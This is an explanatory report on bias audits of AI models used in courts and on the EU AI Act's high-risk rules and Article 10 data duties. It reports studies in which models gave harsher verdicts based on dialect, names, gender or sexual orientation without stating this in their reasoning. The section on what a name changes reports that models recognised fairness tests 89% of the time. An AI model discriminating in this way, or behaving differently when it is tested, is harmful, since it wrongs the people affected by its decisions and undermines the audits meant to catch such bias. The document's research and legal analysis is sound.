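The benchmark also compared scores by age and gender, and by language and region for Swiss cases. In the human rights cases, the classifier scored 60.6 for women and 54.4 for men, although women brought only about a quarter of the training cases. For Swiss cases, the scores were 65.2 in Italian, which made up 5% of the training data, and 70.6 in French. The group with the fewest training cases had the worst score in only four of the ten comparisons, so collecting more cases from small groups would not reliably close the gaps.

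Chalkidis and colleagues then tried four training methods designed to narrow such gaps, and none worked consistently. One method penalises a classifier if its internal representation of a case reveals which group the case belongs to. On US cases grouped by whether the decision was liberal or conservative, it halved a small gap but cut the average score from 78.1 to 41.0. In the Swiss data, another method raised the lowest score among languages from 65.0 to 69.9 but reduced the lowest score among areas of law from 56.9 to 52.6.

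FairLex takes the recorded outcomes as correct, as a test against arrest records does. The Chinese classifier's similar scores for men (60.3) and women (60.1) are therefore not evidence that the courts sentenced both fairly. Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledge that most of their labels are only the judges' interpretation of the law.

### Verdicts that changed with dialect

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested language models for stereotypes learned from general web text. It compared African American English with standard American English without mentioning race. One test used 2,019 tweets in African American English and their standard American English translations, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and the same sentence with "I am". A second test used unrelated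 tweets in each dialect, because people who speak differently may also write about different things.

The researchers presented each tweet as the only evidence in a hypothetical trial and checked which verdict the model gave the higher probability. Across the models tested, the conviction rate was 68.7% for tweets in African American English and 62.1% for those in standard English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the rate of death sentences was 27.7% for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

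The study covered 12 versions of five models, the newest being GPT-4. The percentages show that dialect alone could change a model's decision when the model had little other information. They do not predict what a model would do with a full case file, because a tweet about a bad dream has no bearing on guilt.

Larger models understood the dialect better but showed stronger hidden prejudice against its speakers. Training on human ratings made models' overt statements about African Americans more positive but had no clear effect on the hidden associations. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers filter out openly racist text because they recognise it, while text that mocks a dialect gets through. A provider that searched its training data only for slurs would miss this kind of bias.

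### The counterfactual test, step by step

Most later audits use a counterfactual test, which changes one personal detail in a case and leaves the rest alone. For an invented Dutch burglary case, a provider could proceed as follows:

1. The provider writes a case file about Daan de Vries, a 24-year-old who admits a burglary, has one earlier conviction and works part-time.
2. It makes a copy in which the only change is the name, now Youssef El Amrani.
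3. It runs both files 50 times, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Daan's sentence averages 9.0 months and Youssef's 9.8.
4. It runs a control copy with another common Dutch name, Bram Visser. If Bram also averages 9.8 months, the gap may have little to do with ethnicity.
5. It repeats the comparison with 200 different files and many names.

Suppose the average gap over the 200 files is 0.8 months and the gaps have a standard deviation of 4 months. The 95% interval is:

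0.8 ± 1.96 × 4/√200 = 0.8 ± 0.55

The average gap is probably between about one and six weeks. Because that range excludes zero, the provider has evidence that the names affect the sentence.

### Sentencing audits of models from 2024 and early 2025

Hu and colleagues ran the largest of these tests on judging. They took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and varied 65 attributes, which produced 177,100 versions of the facts. The attributes covered the defendant, victim, lawyer, prosecutor and judge, as well as procedural matters such as the level of the court. Legal experts removed cases in which the law makes an attribute relevant, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery case. The researchers then prompted each of 16 models to act as a judge and sentence the defendant.

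Because tests on so many attributes produce some false alarms, Hu and colleagues checked whether each model had a larger number of statistically significant effects than chance would produce. At the setting that minimises randomness, 14 of the 15 models did.

The study reports effects on the logarithm of sentence length. Converted to approximate percentages, some of the effects that were significant at the 10% level were:

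| Model | Woman instead of man | Ethnic minority instead of Han Chinese | No savings instead of a million yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4 | −3% | +2% | −5% |
| GLM 4 Flash | +6% | −9% | −11% |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | +11% | −12% | −5% |
| Mistral NeMo | +8% | −13% | −12% |
| LFM 7B | not significant | +4% | +8% |

An 11% increase adds about four months to a three-year sentence, but the direction of the bias varies too much to support a general statement about whom language models disfavour. Hu and colleagues write that the biases tend to mirror those of real courts, with women generally treated more leniently. Their detailed results support this only weakly, because five models gave women longer sentences and three gave them shorter ones.

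Other effects seem to be patterns the models learned from court records. Higher courts handle more serious crimes, and GLM 4 gave sentences about 7% longer for the same facts when the case file named a High Court instead of a primary court. But sexual orientation also affected sentences, and Chinese judgments rarely mention it, so court records are probably not the only source of these effects.

More accurate models were also more biased, perhaps because they had learned more of the courts' habits. None was accurate enough to use, as their predictions differed from the real sentence by 65 months on average. Models that also process images can be just as inaccurate. In *Judging by Appearances?* (2025), all but one of the models predicted bail decisions with less than 50% accuracy.

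*Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?*, a second, smaller sentencing audit, analysed 3,236 sentences from six models and found that heterosexual defendants received longer sentences on average than LGBTQ defendants. Hu and colleagues found the opposite in several models, which gave gay or bisexual defendants slightly longer sentences. No model in the smaller audit mentioned sexual orientation in its explanation, so a judge who read only the stated reasons would not have noticed the difference.

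Human judges are an imperfect standard. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, and the models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. Such consistency would make a defendant's sentence depend less on which judge hears the case, but it would not reveal a bias that all of a model's answers share.

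### Smaller effects in newer models

*When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on short cases from ten fields. Changing a name or stated race altered 2.2% of decisions on average. Trivial edits, such as a change of punctuation, altered about 5%, so the demographic effect was no larger than noise. The rate in criminal justice was close to zero.

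This is encouraging, but the criminal justice sample was small. Each model judged only about ten pairs in which a name or race changed. A model that altered one decision in 20 would show no change in ten pairs about 60% of the time. The test also counted only changes between fixed options, so it could miss a prison sentence that was a few months longer. When Basu and Chakraborty built cases from real COMPAS records, GPT-5.2 changed its decisions more often than the models had on the invented cases.

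The proposed remedy was to have the language model only extract facts from the file and let a fixed rule make the decision. This reduced changes of all kinds in seven of nine models. In GPT-5.2 it increased them from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because the model extracted the facts inconsistently.

The most careful null result comes from Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026). They sent five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients, varying only the name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points. Being listed first in a ranking had at least as much effect as any demographic difference they measured.

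Their study did not include court cases, and neither of these newer audits measured sentence length on a scale close to that of the Chinese one. Large effects from names alone now look unlikely in leading models, but researchers have not ruled out smaller ones in sentencing.

The choice of test cases can also hide bias. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,800 answers from 11 models about how to handle emergency calls. Bias appeared when the seriousness of the incident was unclear and largely disappeared when it was obvious. Gender bias was much stronger in Mandarin, and racial bias was stronger in English. A court tool therefore needs tests on close cases, in the language the court uses.

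### What else a name changes

A name can suggest social class, age, religion or recent immigration as well as ethnicity. If a model gives Youssef a longer sentence than Daan, it may be responding to any of these. A provider can reduce this problem, but not eliminate it, by using many names and matching them for class and age.

Testing only with names can also miss bias, because a name may be too weak a signal of race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary and legal advice, with race signalled through names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. Names produced little difference between Black and white users, while dialect and explicit labels often did. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, Black users appeared to receive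 more favourable answers than white users under some signals and less favourable answers under others. A provider that tested only names could therefore report that its tool was fair even if the dialect in a defendant's written statement affected the result.

Removing names from a case can leave other clues to gender. Harašta and colleagues gave four models a Czech custody case in two versions, one about Adam and Eve and one about "Parent1" and "Parent2". In both versions the second parent had taken parental leave and earned less, which may have suggested a woman. The named version produced some large differences between how Adam and Eve were treated. For example, when one parent had repeatedly been violent towards the other, GPT-5 nano proposed on average 2% of the care time for a violent Adam and 22% for a violent Eve. With neutral labels, the figures were 15% for a violent Parent1 and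 5% for a violent Parent2. Harašta and colleagues call the results preliminary because there were at most 20 runs for each version and the answers varied widely.

Models may also detect that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models several identical applications under different names, the models ranked them all equally. The models identified the request as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time when asked afterwards what it was for. The researchers had to vary the quality of the applications to hide the purpose.

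A deeper limitation is that the counterfactual test can't detect bias that entered before anyone wrote the file. If police stop young men like Youssef more often, he may have three earlier convictions where Daan would have one, but the test gives both men the same record.

### Data inherited from another company's model

Suppose a small company builds a drafting assistant on a model it rents from a large AI developer. It writes the prompts and fine-tunes the model on 5,000 rulings. The company can trace those rulings, check them for differences between groups and document the results. It can't do this for the web pages and books the developer used to train the model, because it has no access to them. Even if the rulings were flawless, the assistant could still treat defendants differently because of their dialect, having learned to do so from the developer's data.

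If the assistant counts as high-risk under the AI Act, the company is its provider and must meet the data requirements in Article 10. The Act is unclear on whether these requirements also cover the maker's original training data.

The argument for a broad reading starts from Article 3, which defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters. Nearly all of the assistant's parameters were fitted using the maker's data. If those data didn't count as training data, a provider could avoid most of its data duties by buying a model instead of training one.

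Supporters of a narrow reading can argue that the maker of the general-purpose model did not assemble its data for use in courts, and that the Act regulates such makers in a separate chapter. That chapter doesn't require their training data to be representative of defendants in any particular country. On this view, the provider is responsible for the data it chose itself, meaning the 5,000 rulings and its validation and testing data. A company that only wrote prompts might be responsible for its testing data alone, because Article 10(6) limits the duties to testing data for systems developed without techniques that involve training a model. Supporters of the broad reading can reply that this exception suits hand-written rules much better than a language model.

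The broad reading fits the definition better, but it requires an examination that the provider cannot carry out. A workable middle position is for the provider to examine its own data fully, obtain what information it can about the model maker's data, and test the finished system for biases it could have inherited.

The provider can obtain only limited information about the training data. Article 53 requires model makers to give companies that build on their models documentation on the type and origin of the training data and how the makers selected and cleaned them. Makers must also publish a summary of the training content, which the Act's recitals describe as "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". Neither duty requires makers to give the provider the data themselves. Makers must describe their methods for detecting bias in a fuller file, which they must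 show to regulators on request but need not show to customers. Makers of free and open-source models are exempt from preparing the customer documentation and the regulators' file unless the model poses systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary.

Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to set out in a written agreement the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A small company may have little power to negotiate with a large AI developer, but a justice ministry buying tools for every court in the country would have more, and could make the maker's bias tests a condition of the contract.

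Testing a model's outputs can make up for some of the missing information, because it measures how inherited bias affects the court's task, wherever that bias came from. For a model trained on much of the web, this is probably more informative than reading samples of the training text, since nobody can reliably predict from a web page how training on it will affect a sentence for burglary.

But a provider can test only the traits and signals it thinks of, and a bad result doesn't identify the cause. If the assistant treats Youssef more harshly, the cause might be the web text, the maker's later training or the company's own rulings, and each would need a different remedy. The provider can narrow down the cause by running the same test on the model before and after fine-tuning. If the gap appears only afterwards, the 5,000 rulings are the likely cause.

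The maker's undisclosed data can also make the provider's accuracy tests unreliable. Published judgments are on the web, so the model may have already learned the outcomes of the test cases. Unpublished rulings, or rulings issued after the maker finished collecting its data, make a safer test set. The provider also needs to repeat its tests whenever the maker replaces the model, because the earlier results apply only to the old version.

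## 2024–2026: which court-related systems the AI Act treats as high-risk

The data duties in Article 10 apply only to high-risk systems. A tool that predicts reoffending, a drafting assistant and a transcription program can all be trained on unrepresentative data, but the Act does not classify all three as high-risk.

Article 6(2) makes a court tool high-risk if its intended purpose matches a use listed in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas, including law enforcement and the administration of justice, but only the uses listed within each area count. The two most relevant here are point 8(a), which covers systems that help judicial authorities with facts and law, and point 6(d), which covers systems that assess a person's risk of offending or reoffending.

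The most detailed guide to both points is the draft guidelines that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy (2026), the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. There was no sign of one by late November. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) does not list the guidelines among the topics national representatives discussed on 18 November. The Commission had said it would consult this board again before adoption, and the board expects to meet next in early March. This is weak evidence of a delay, since the Commission could consult the board's members in writing.

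### Intended purpose and general-purpose chatbots

A provider cannot avoid the high-risk class just by describing its product vaguely. If a company sells a chatbot for "any professional task" and its materials do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Terms of service that rule out judicial work would not help if the company's sales examples show a judge using the chatbot to draft a ruling.

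A court can also make a system high-risk by changing its use. If it repurposes a chatbot to draft rulings when the chatbot's maker genuinely excludes judicial work, the court may become the provider under Article 25. It would then face the same difficulty with inherited training data as the company that built a drafting assistant on another company's model.

### Tools that assist judges

Point 8(a) describes two activities: researching and interpreting facts and law, and applying the law to a concrete set of facts. Although the text joins them with "and", the European Commission says a tool that assists with only one is covered, because help with either can matter a great deal to an individual decision. A tool can be covered even if it does not recommend an outcome.

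Whether a system is high-risk under point 8(a) depends on its intended user as well as its function. The point covers tools for judicial authorities and those acting on their behalf, such as a psychologist whom the court appoints to write a report, but not tools for the parties, their lawyers or the experts they hire. A program that analyses precedents is therefore high-risk if its provider intends it for judges, but outside point 8(a) if the provider intends it only for law firms. This distinction makes some sense, because the other side can contest a lawyer's biased selection of cases but may never see the selection a judge received.

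Public prosecutors usually come under the law enforcement uses in point 6. Whether they also count as a judicial authority depends partly on how independent they are from the government under national law.

Point 8(a) also applies to alternative dispute resolution, meaning procedures such as arbitration that settle a dispute outside the courts, but only if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. An arbitrator's award normally has such effects. Mediation usually ends in a voluntary agreement, so point 8(a) mostly doesn't cover tools for mediators. In a consumer dispute, the outcome only needs to bind the trader.

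The European Commission works through a number of court tools, and for several of them it also identifies an added function that could change the result:

| What the tool does | Class under the draft | What could change the class |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment from the facts and submissions | High-risk | |
| Drafts payment orders for undisputed debts from templates | High-risk | |
| Selects precedents by analysing the facts and suggests how they apply | High-risk | |
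| Searches case law by keyword or area of law | Outside | Drawing legal conclusions from the results |
| Assigns cases by judges' workload, specialism and holidays | Outside | Assessing whether the court has jurisdiction |
| Builds a timeline of events documented in the evidence | Outside | Evaluating the evidence |
| Transcribes hearings | Outside | Selecting the key arguments |
| Sorts new claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | Exempt under Article 6(3) | Recommending whether a claim is admissible |
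| Improves the style of a finished judgment | Exempt under Article 6(3) | Changing the content |

The line between searching and interpreting is less clear than the table suggests. The European Commission gives "identifying the relevant legal aspects and summarising the text" as an example of assistance that is likely to be high-risk. Yet it exempts a public case-law database that summarises published decisions and search results, because it considers these narrow procedural tasks. Perhaps the difference is that the database summarises each decision without regard to the facts of a pending case. But a judge with forty results will probably read the summaries first, and a model that regularly leaves out one kind of argument could influence which decisions the judge opens.

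### Reoffending scores and the ban on predicting crime from profiles

Point 6(d) covers systems for law enforcement authorities, which the European Commission takes to include judicial authorities acting in criminal matters. The Commission's examples include a score that police calculate for a detained young suspect, a tool that supports probation officers' parole assessments, a prison's prediction of reoffending, and an estimate of recidivism for a criminal court. A European counterpart to COMPAS would clearly be covered. Software that predicts where burglaries will happen would not be covered if it makes no predictions about identifiable people, even though the earlier Oakland example showed that such software can create a feedback loop.

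Article 5(1)(d) bans outright AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or likely behaviour. The ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*.

Whether a system is banned or high-risk depends mostly on whether it relies solely on profiling. According to the European Commission, it does not if it supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime, such as a conviction or the basis for a reasonable suspicion. It would almost certainly be illegal for the police to run the three-input predictor described earlier on every resident of the eastern district to find future offenders. Article 5 would permit a probation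 officer to use the same formula to assess a convicted burglar, but that use would be high-risk.

The Commission's reading is the more plausible one, because point 6(d) expressly lists reoffending assessments as high-risk and a broader ban would leave it with very little to cover. One could still argue that the forecast relies solely on profiling. The conviction proves that the man committed the last burglary, but the forecast of the next one may come entirely from his age, arrest count and address. The conviction only makes the score permissible under Article 5, and does not make the prediction more accurate or less biased.

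The draft guidelines are also confusing about criminal history. In its explanation of point 6(d), the European Commission excludes assessments based solely on a person's past criminal behaviour. Taken literally, this could exempt a tool that used only prior arrests and convictions from the data duties, even though uneven policing distorts those inputs. But the Commission's examples suggest that such a tool would be covered. One is a prison tool that may use an offender's prior record, which the Commission treats as high-risk because the person has already been convicted or detained on suspicion. The final guidelines should make this explicit.

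### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A system can match a use in Annex III and still escape the high-risk class if it does not materially influence decisions. Under Article 6(3) the provider has to show that the system does at least one of the following:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, such as the wording of a finished judgment.
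- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as indexing a case file.

Providers make this assessment themselves, but the European Commission wants them to read the conditions narrowly. A program that gathers a person's convictions and probation reports into a file for an officer can qualify as preparatory. A program that ranks those documents or labels some of them "less useful" evaluates them, so its task is no longer narrowly procedural. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

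Providers also cannot avoid the rules by splitting a product into parts. In the tool for repetitive claims described earlier, the part that extracts and clusters facts could be exempt if a court used it alone. But because it works with the search and drafting parts, and their joint output can influence the decision, the European Commission assesses them as one system. The same applies to AI agents that pass work to one another.

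Reoffending scores cannot qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption, because it excludes any Annex III system that profiles people. The three-input predictor clearly does so, since it automatically processes personal data to predict someone's behaviour. It would be high-risk even if its provider called the score "background information for the judge", unless the provider could show that such a simple formula is not an AI system. The European Commission also takes the view that risk scores in criminal courts involve profiling and that none of the exceptions therefore apply.

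Tools that draft rulings are also classed as high-risk, even if they don't profile anyone. Drafting the reasoning in a contract dispute, for example, is too close to the decision to count as a procedural or preparatory task.

### Why a human decision does not change the class

When classifying a system, the European Commission looks at what it is for. Providers of court software often stress that a judge makes the final decision, but this is mostly irrelevant to classification because a judge's signature does not change the purpose of a tool that drafts rulings. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider cannot also use that oversight as a reason to avoid the high-risk requirements.

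The wording of point 8(a) suggests that a system can be high-risk even when a judge makes the decision. The point covers systems that "assist" a judicial authority, which implies that a judge is still deciding. If a judge's presence were enough to take a system out of the high-risk class, point 8(a) would apply to almost nothing. The Wisconsin case of Paul Zilly also suggests that a tool can have a large influence when a person is in charge. A judge made every decision in that case, but he rejected the agreed jail term after seeing a COMPAS score.

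Human involvement can still help show what the software does. If a program corrects the grammar of a judgment that the judge has already finished, the order of work helps to show that the program only improves a completed human activity. The provider cannot make that argument if the program writes the first draft, however carefully the judge corrects it.

### The transcription boundary

Of the exclusions, the one for speech-to-text software is the hardest to justify. The European Commission describes a system that transcribes hearings, separates the speakers and adds punctuation, and whose transcripts become part of the case file. It accepts that inaccurate transcripts may affect fundamental rights, but leaves the system outside point 8(a) because it considers turning speech into text a technical and largely clerical task that does not involve researching or interpreting facts or law. The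 system remains outside point 8(a) even if it is used to search the transcript for the moment when someone discussed a topic.

The objection is that a transcript can determine which facts the judge has to interpret. Speech recognition tends to make more mistakes with accents that were rare in its training recordings, so its errors may fall mainly on migrants or speakers of a regional dialect. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. In an invented example, if the rate were 5% for a witness with a common accent and 15% for one with a rare accent, 3,000 words of testimony would contain 150 errors for the first witness and 450 for the second. If one error in fifty changed the meaning, for instance by dropping a "not", the first transcript would have three such errors and the second nine. A judge reading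 the second transcript might conclude that the witness had contradicted herself.

The software in the Commission's example goes slightly beyond writing down sounds, because it can recognise legal terms and names and adjust the vocabulary to fit. If its training data included few examples of a witness's pronunciation, it may replace an unclear word with a plausible legal term that she never used. That replacement is a guess at her meaning, which is still far from applying the law.

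The text of the Act probably supports the European Commission's argument better. Annex III sorts systems by purpose, not by how much damage their errors could do. If possible damage were the test, document scanners and ordinary case-management software might become high-risk as well. Parties can also check a transcript against the recording if the court keeps one, although a defendant without a lawyer may not know to do so.

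Whether court software is high-risk depends heavily on how the court buys it. A transcription program on its own is not high-risk, so Article 10 does not require its provider to check whether the training recordings represent the people who speak in court. If a provider combines the same program with a tool that summarises testimony and suggests findings, the European Commission's rule on combined systems would probably make the whole product high-risk, even though the program would make the same errors with accents in both cases.

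A court that buys transcription separately can make up for this by requiring the provider, in the contract, to compare automatic transcripts with careful human ones for speakers of each common accent in the district. The contract could also require the provider to report errors that change the meaning separately from spelling mistakes. The draft gives no error rates for different groups of speakers, so the court would need these results to know whether the software is accurate enough for the people who speak in its hearings.

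## What Article 10 of the AI Act requires of a provider, item by item

In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus moved Article 10's rules on sensitive data from paragraph 5 to a new Article 4a and adjusted the cross-references. It did not change the other requirements, which date from 2024. Providers of court tools do not have to comply until December 2027, because the same amendment postponed the rules for their kind of high-risk system, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

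### How "free of errors" became "to the best extent possible"

The European Commission's 2021 proposal required data sets to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", which no provider working with court records could have achieved. In January 2022 the French presidency of the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, added "to the best extent possible". The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text* (2022) explains that data sets can never be completely free of errors. The European Parliament's amendments of June 2023, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, instead required data to be "sufficiently representative", "appropriately vetted for errors" and as complete as possible for the intended purpose. The 2024 text uses the Council's phrase for errors and completeness and Parliament's "sufficiently" for representativeness. Parliament's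 wording on errors would have regulated how carefully a provider checks its data, whereas the adopted wording regulates the data themselves. A provider that checked its data but left in errors it could have removed might have satisfied Parliament's version, but would probably breach the Act. The Commission's online summary of Article 10 still uses the phrase "free of errors", but has no legal force.

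### A tool for tenancy disputes

A hypothetical company sells software to a country's courts for cases in which a landlord wants to evict a tenant over unpaid rent. The software reads the landlord's claim and the tenant's defence, then suggests eviction, a payment plan or refusal of the claim. The company has 12,000 rulings that three city courts made between 2016 and 2025. The software is high-risk because it helps judges apply the law to the facts of a case.

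Article 10(2) requires data governance practices that suit the system's intended purpose. It lists eight subjects, (a) to (h), that these practices must cover "in particular", so the list is a minimum. It sets no format for the records, although much of this material also belongs in the technical file. According to Recital 67, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, a small company can pay certified specialists to verify its data governance.

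### Points (a) to (c): design, origin and preparation

Point (a) covers the relevant design choices. The biggest one for this tool is which rulings to train it on. In 7,000 of the 12,000 cases the tenant never responded, and judges who heard no defence ordered eviction 95% of the time. In the 5,000 contested cases they ordered it 50% of the time. A model trained on all 12,000 rulings would learn an eviction rate of 76%, although judges will use the tool only in contested cases. The company therefore leaves out the uncontested rulings. A dated memo would record both options, their eviction rates and the name of the person who decided.

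Point (b) covers the collection process, the origin of the data and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. The rulings come from court registries, but the arrears figures in them mostly come from landlords, who calculated them to support a claim. The company should keep a log of who supplied each batch, when, and why the information was first collected. Suppose the company discovers that only one housing association counts service charges as rent. Without the log, a later developer might conclude that this association's tenants owe more.

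Courts may be reluctant to hand over unpublished files. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, a 2026 set of guiding questions for compliance, quotes a recital that suggests bringing the algorithm to the data, so the company could train its model on the courts' own computers. Parliament had wanted to allow contracts that made the deployer responsible for breaches of Article 10 if only the deployer held the data and the provider had no access to it. The adopted article has no such clause, so the company cannot use Article 10 to pass responsibility to the courts.

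Point (c) covers data preparation, including labelling, cleaning and updating. Two lawyers read the rulings and label each outcome. When both label the same 400 rulings, they disagree on 48, mostly cases in which the judge ordered eviction but suspended it while the tenant paid off the debt. One lawyer has been labelling these as evictions and the other as payment plans. The company settles on "payment plan", writes the rule into a labelling manual and has the lawyers correct the earlier labels. It also replaces outcomes that an appeal court later overturned. The manual, its earlier versions and the count of disagreements would show what the company did.

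### Points (d) and (e): assumptions and suitability

Point (d) requires the provider to formulate its assumptions, especially about what the data measure and represent. The tenancy data from the civil court have the same problem here as arrest records, because the label is what a judge ordered, which may differ from what the law required.

Some assumptions are harder to notice. Suppose tenants can ask for a lower rent if their home is in bad repair, and in the rulings 30% of tenants with a lawyer raised this defence, compared with 8% of those without one. If the company treats silence about repairs as evidence that the home was sound, the model will learn to rate the cases of tenants without lawyers as weak. A useful record would list each assumption, the evidence for it and what would go wrong if it were false. The company could test this one by comparing a sample of rulings with municipal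 inspection reports.

Point (d) does not itself require every assumption to be true, so a provider could write "past rulings were correct" and do nothing further. But paragraph 3 requires the data to be relevant to the intended purpose, which is hard to argue if the provider's own notes show that a key assumption is false.

Point (e) requires an assessment of whether the provider has enough suitable data. Suppose a 2023 reform required judges to consider how an eviction would affect children. Only 1,400 of the 5,000 contested rulings came after the reform, and the older ones are a poor guide to cases involving families. The company could use the older rulings only for issues that the reform did not change. It would record the assessment in a table showing how many cases of each type the tool needs, why it needs that many, and how many the company has.

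The Commission's proposal called for a "prior" assessment, but the adopted text dropped "prior" at Parliament's suggestion. A provider may therefore update the assessment as it learns more. Starting it after training would still be unwise, because a company that has already spent its money has a strong incentive to find the data adequate.

### Points (f) to (h): bias and gaps

Point (f) requires the provider to examine the data for biases that are likely to harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination. In the contested rulings, judges ordered eviction for 62% of the 450 tenants who needed an interpreter and 49% of the rest. The company would check whether the length of arrears, the defences raised or the conduct of the hearings explained the difference. It would repeat the comparison for other groups, using the methods described earlier, and report which groups it could not test and why.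 Whether it may use data on ethnicity for this depends on Article 4a.

The reach of point (f) is disputed. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) reads it as a duty to examine the data that go into a system, while most fairness measures concern the system's outputs. On a strict reading, the company could study the rulings without checking whom its tool suggests evicting. That fits the wording of Article 10, but a provider can hardly meet two of the Act's other requirements without looking at outputs. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include the metrics used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts", and Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to fundamental rights.

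Meding also points out that a provider has to judge in advance which biases are "likely" to cause discrimination, which may be impossible for large models. The tenancy company can judge this more easily than most providers because it knows what its tool will do and can test it on past cases.

Point (g) requires appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases found under point (f). These measures need not be statistical. Suppose the company reads the 450 files and finds that in 150 of them the court held the hearing without an interpreter, although the tenant had asked for one. Judges ordered eviction in 76% of those cases. Leaving those cases out of the training data lowers the group's eviction rate from 62% to 55%, but it also removes a third of the rulings on a small group. The company might still decide to use only the 300 sound rulings.

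The record should include the results before and after the change. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for language models that assess compliance with AI rules, legal experts scored descriptions of AI systems against Article 10. One expert gave a system only a moderate score partly because its documentation described mitigation techniques but not their effects.

Point (h) concerns remaining gaps and shortcomings, but only relevant ones that prevent compliance with the Act. The Commission's proposal referred to "any possible" gaps. The tenancy data contain no rulings from rural courts and no disputes that the parties settled. The missing settlements may be tolerable, since the tool advises judges on cases that did not settle, but the missing rural rulings are a more serious problem if rural judges will use the tool. The company can obtain such rulings or restrict the tool to cities. It could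 show that it had dealt with the gaps by listing each one with a remedy, a deadline and a responsible person.

### Paragraph 3: relevant, representative and accurate data

Paragraph 2 mostly sets out what the provider must do, and paragraph 3 sets a standard for the data. Judged against the system's intended purpose, the data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative". They must also be as complete and as free of errors as the provider can make them.

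Suppose rural courts hear 30% of the country's contested eviction cases, and the company adds 1,000 rural rulings to its remaining 4,850. Rural cases now make up 17% of the data. This may be "sufficiently" representative, since the term does not require exact proportions. If arrears cases are similar everywhere, 1,000 may be plenty. If rural tenants often rent a farmhouse along with their job, even a 30% share might contain too few cases to learn how judges treat such arrangements. The company would need separate results for rural cases to tell whether it has enough.

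The data must also have "appropriate statistical properties", including for the people in relation to whom the system will be used. Those people are the tenants and landlords, not the judges who use the system. A data set that represented every judge perfectly but included hardly any elderly tenants could fail this requirement.

Parliament wanted paragraph 3 to mention labels expressly. The adopted paragraph does not, but recital 67 does, and *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) reproduces that recital in its guidance on Article 10. The omission probably makes little difference, because a label is part of a training record, so a case outcome labelled wrongly is an error in the data, just as an incorrect rent figure would be.

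Providers may meet the standard through a combination of data sets. *PETLP* (2025), which proposes a procedure for using social media data in research, reads paragraph 3 as a duty about the statistical properties of the data as a whole. That reading is sensible if the company combines city and rural rulings into one training set. It would not justify training on both but testing only on city rulings, because the test would not measure how the system performs for rural tenants.

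### Paragraph 4: the setting in which courts will use the tool

Under paragraph 4, data sets must take into account the features of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting, as far as the intended purpose requires. The Act does not define these four adjectives, but the tenancy tool suggests what each could mean.

Geographical differences include local housing conditions. A judge may be more reluctant to order eviction in a city where the tenant would be unlikely to find another home. One of the experts in *AIReg-Bench* gave a low score to a provider that had treated some places as substitutes for others known to be different. The tenancy company would make the same mistake if it assumed city rulings could substitute for rural ones.

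Context could include the law and economic conditions at the time. If the government restricted evictions during the pandemic, rulings from those months would make judges seem more lenient than they are now. Behaviour could include how tenants take part in the case. Some tenants send a detailed defence and others write two lines and explain the rest in court, so a tool that uses only written defences would have less information about the second group.

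The functional setting is easy to overlook. This tool will process the claim and the defence before the hearing, but rulings contain the judge's own evaluation, such as "the tenant credibly explained that she had lost her job", which will not exist yet when a judge uses the tool. The company should train and test on the documents as the parties filed them, and record when each one entered the file.

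### Paragraph 6: systems without a trained model

If the developer does not train a model, paragraph 6 limits these duties to the testing data. Housing lawyers could write the tenancy tool by hand as a set of rules, such as "suggest a payment plan if the tenant owes less than three months' rent and has a regular income". There would then be no training data to examine. The Commission's summary is misleading here too, because it says the requirements apply to all data sets, even when no model is trained.

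The exemption makes sense for the data, but hand-written rules can carry the same prejudice as old rulings. If the lawyers believe that people on benefits rarely keep to a payment plan, their rules may make eviction more likely for those tenants. Good testing data are then the only protection Article 10 offers. Applying the exemption to a prompted language model raises the separate problem of inherited data discussed earlier.

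### Article 15(4): systems that keep learning

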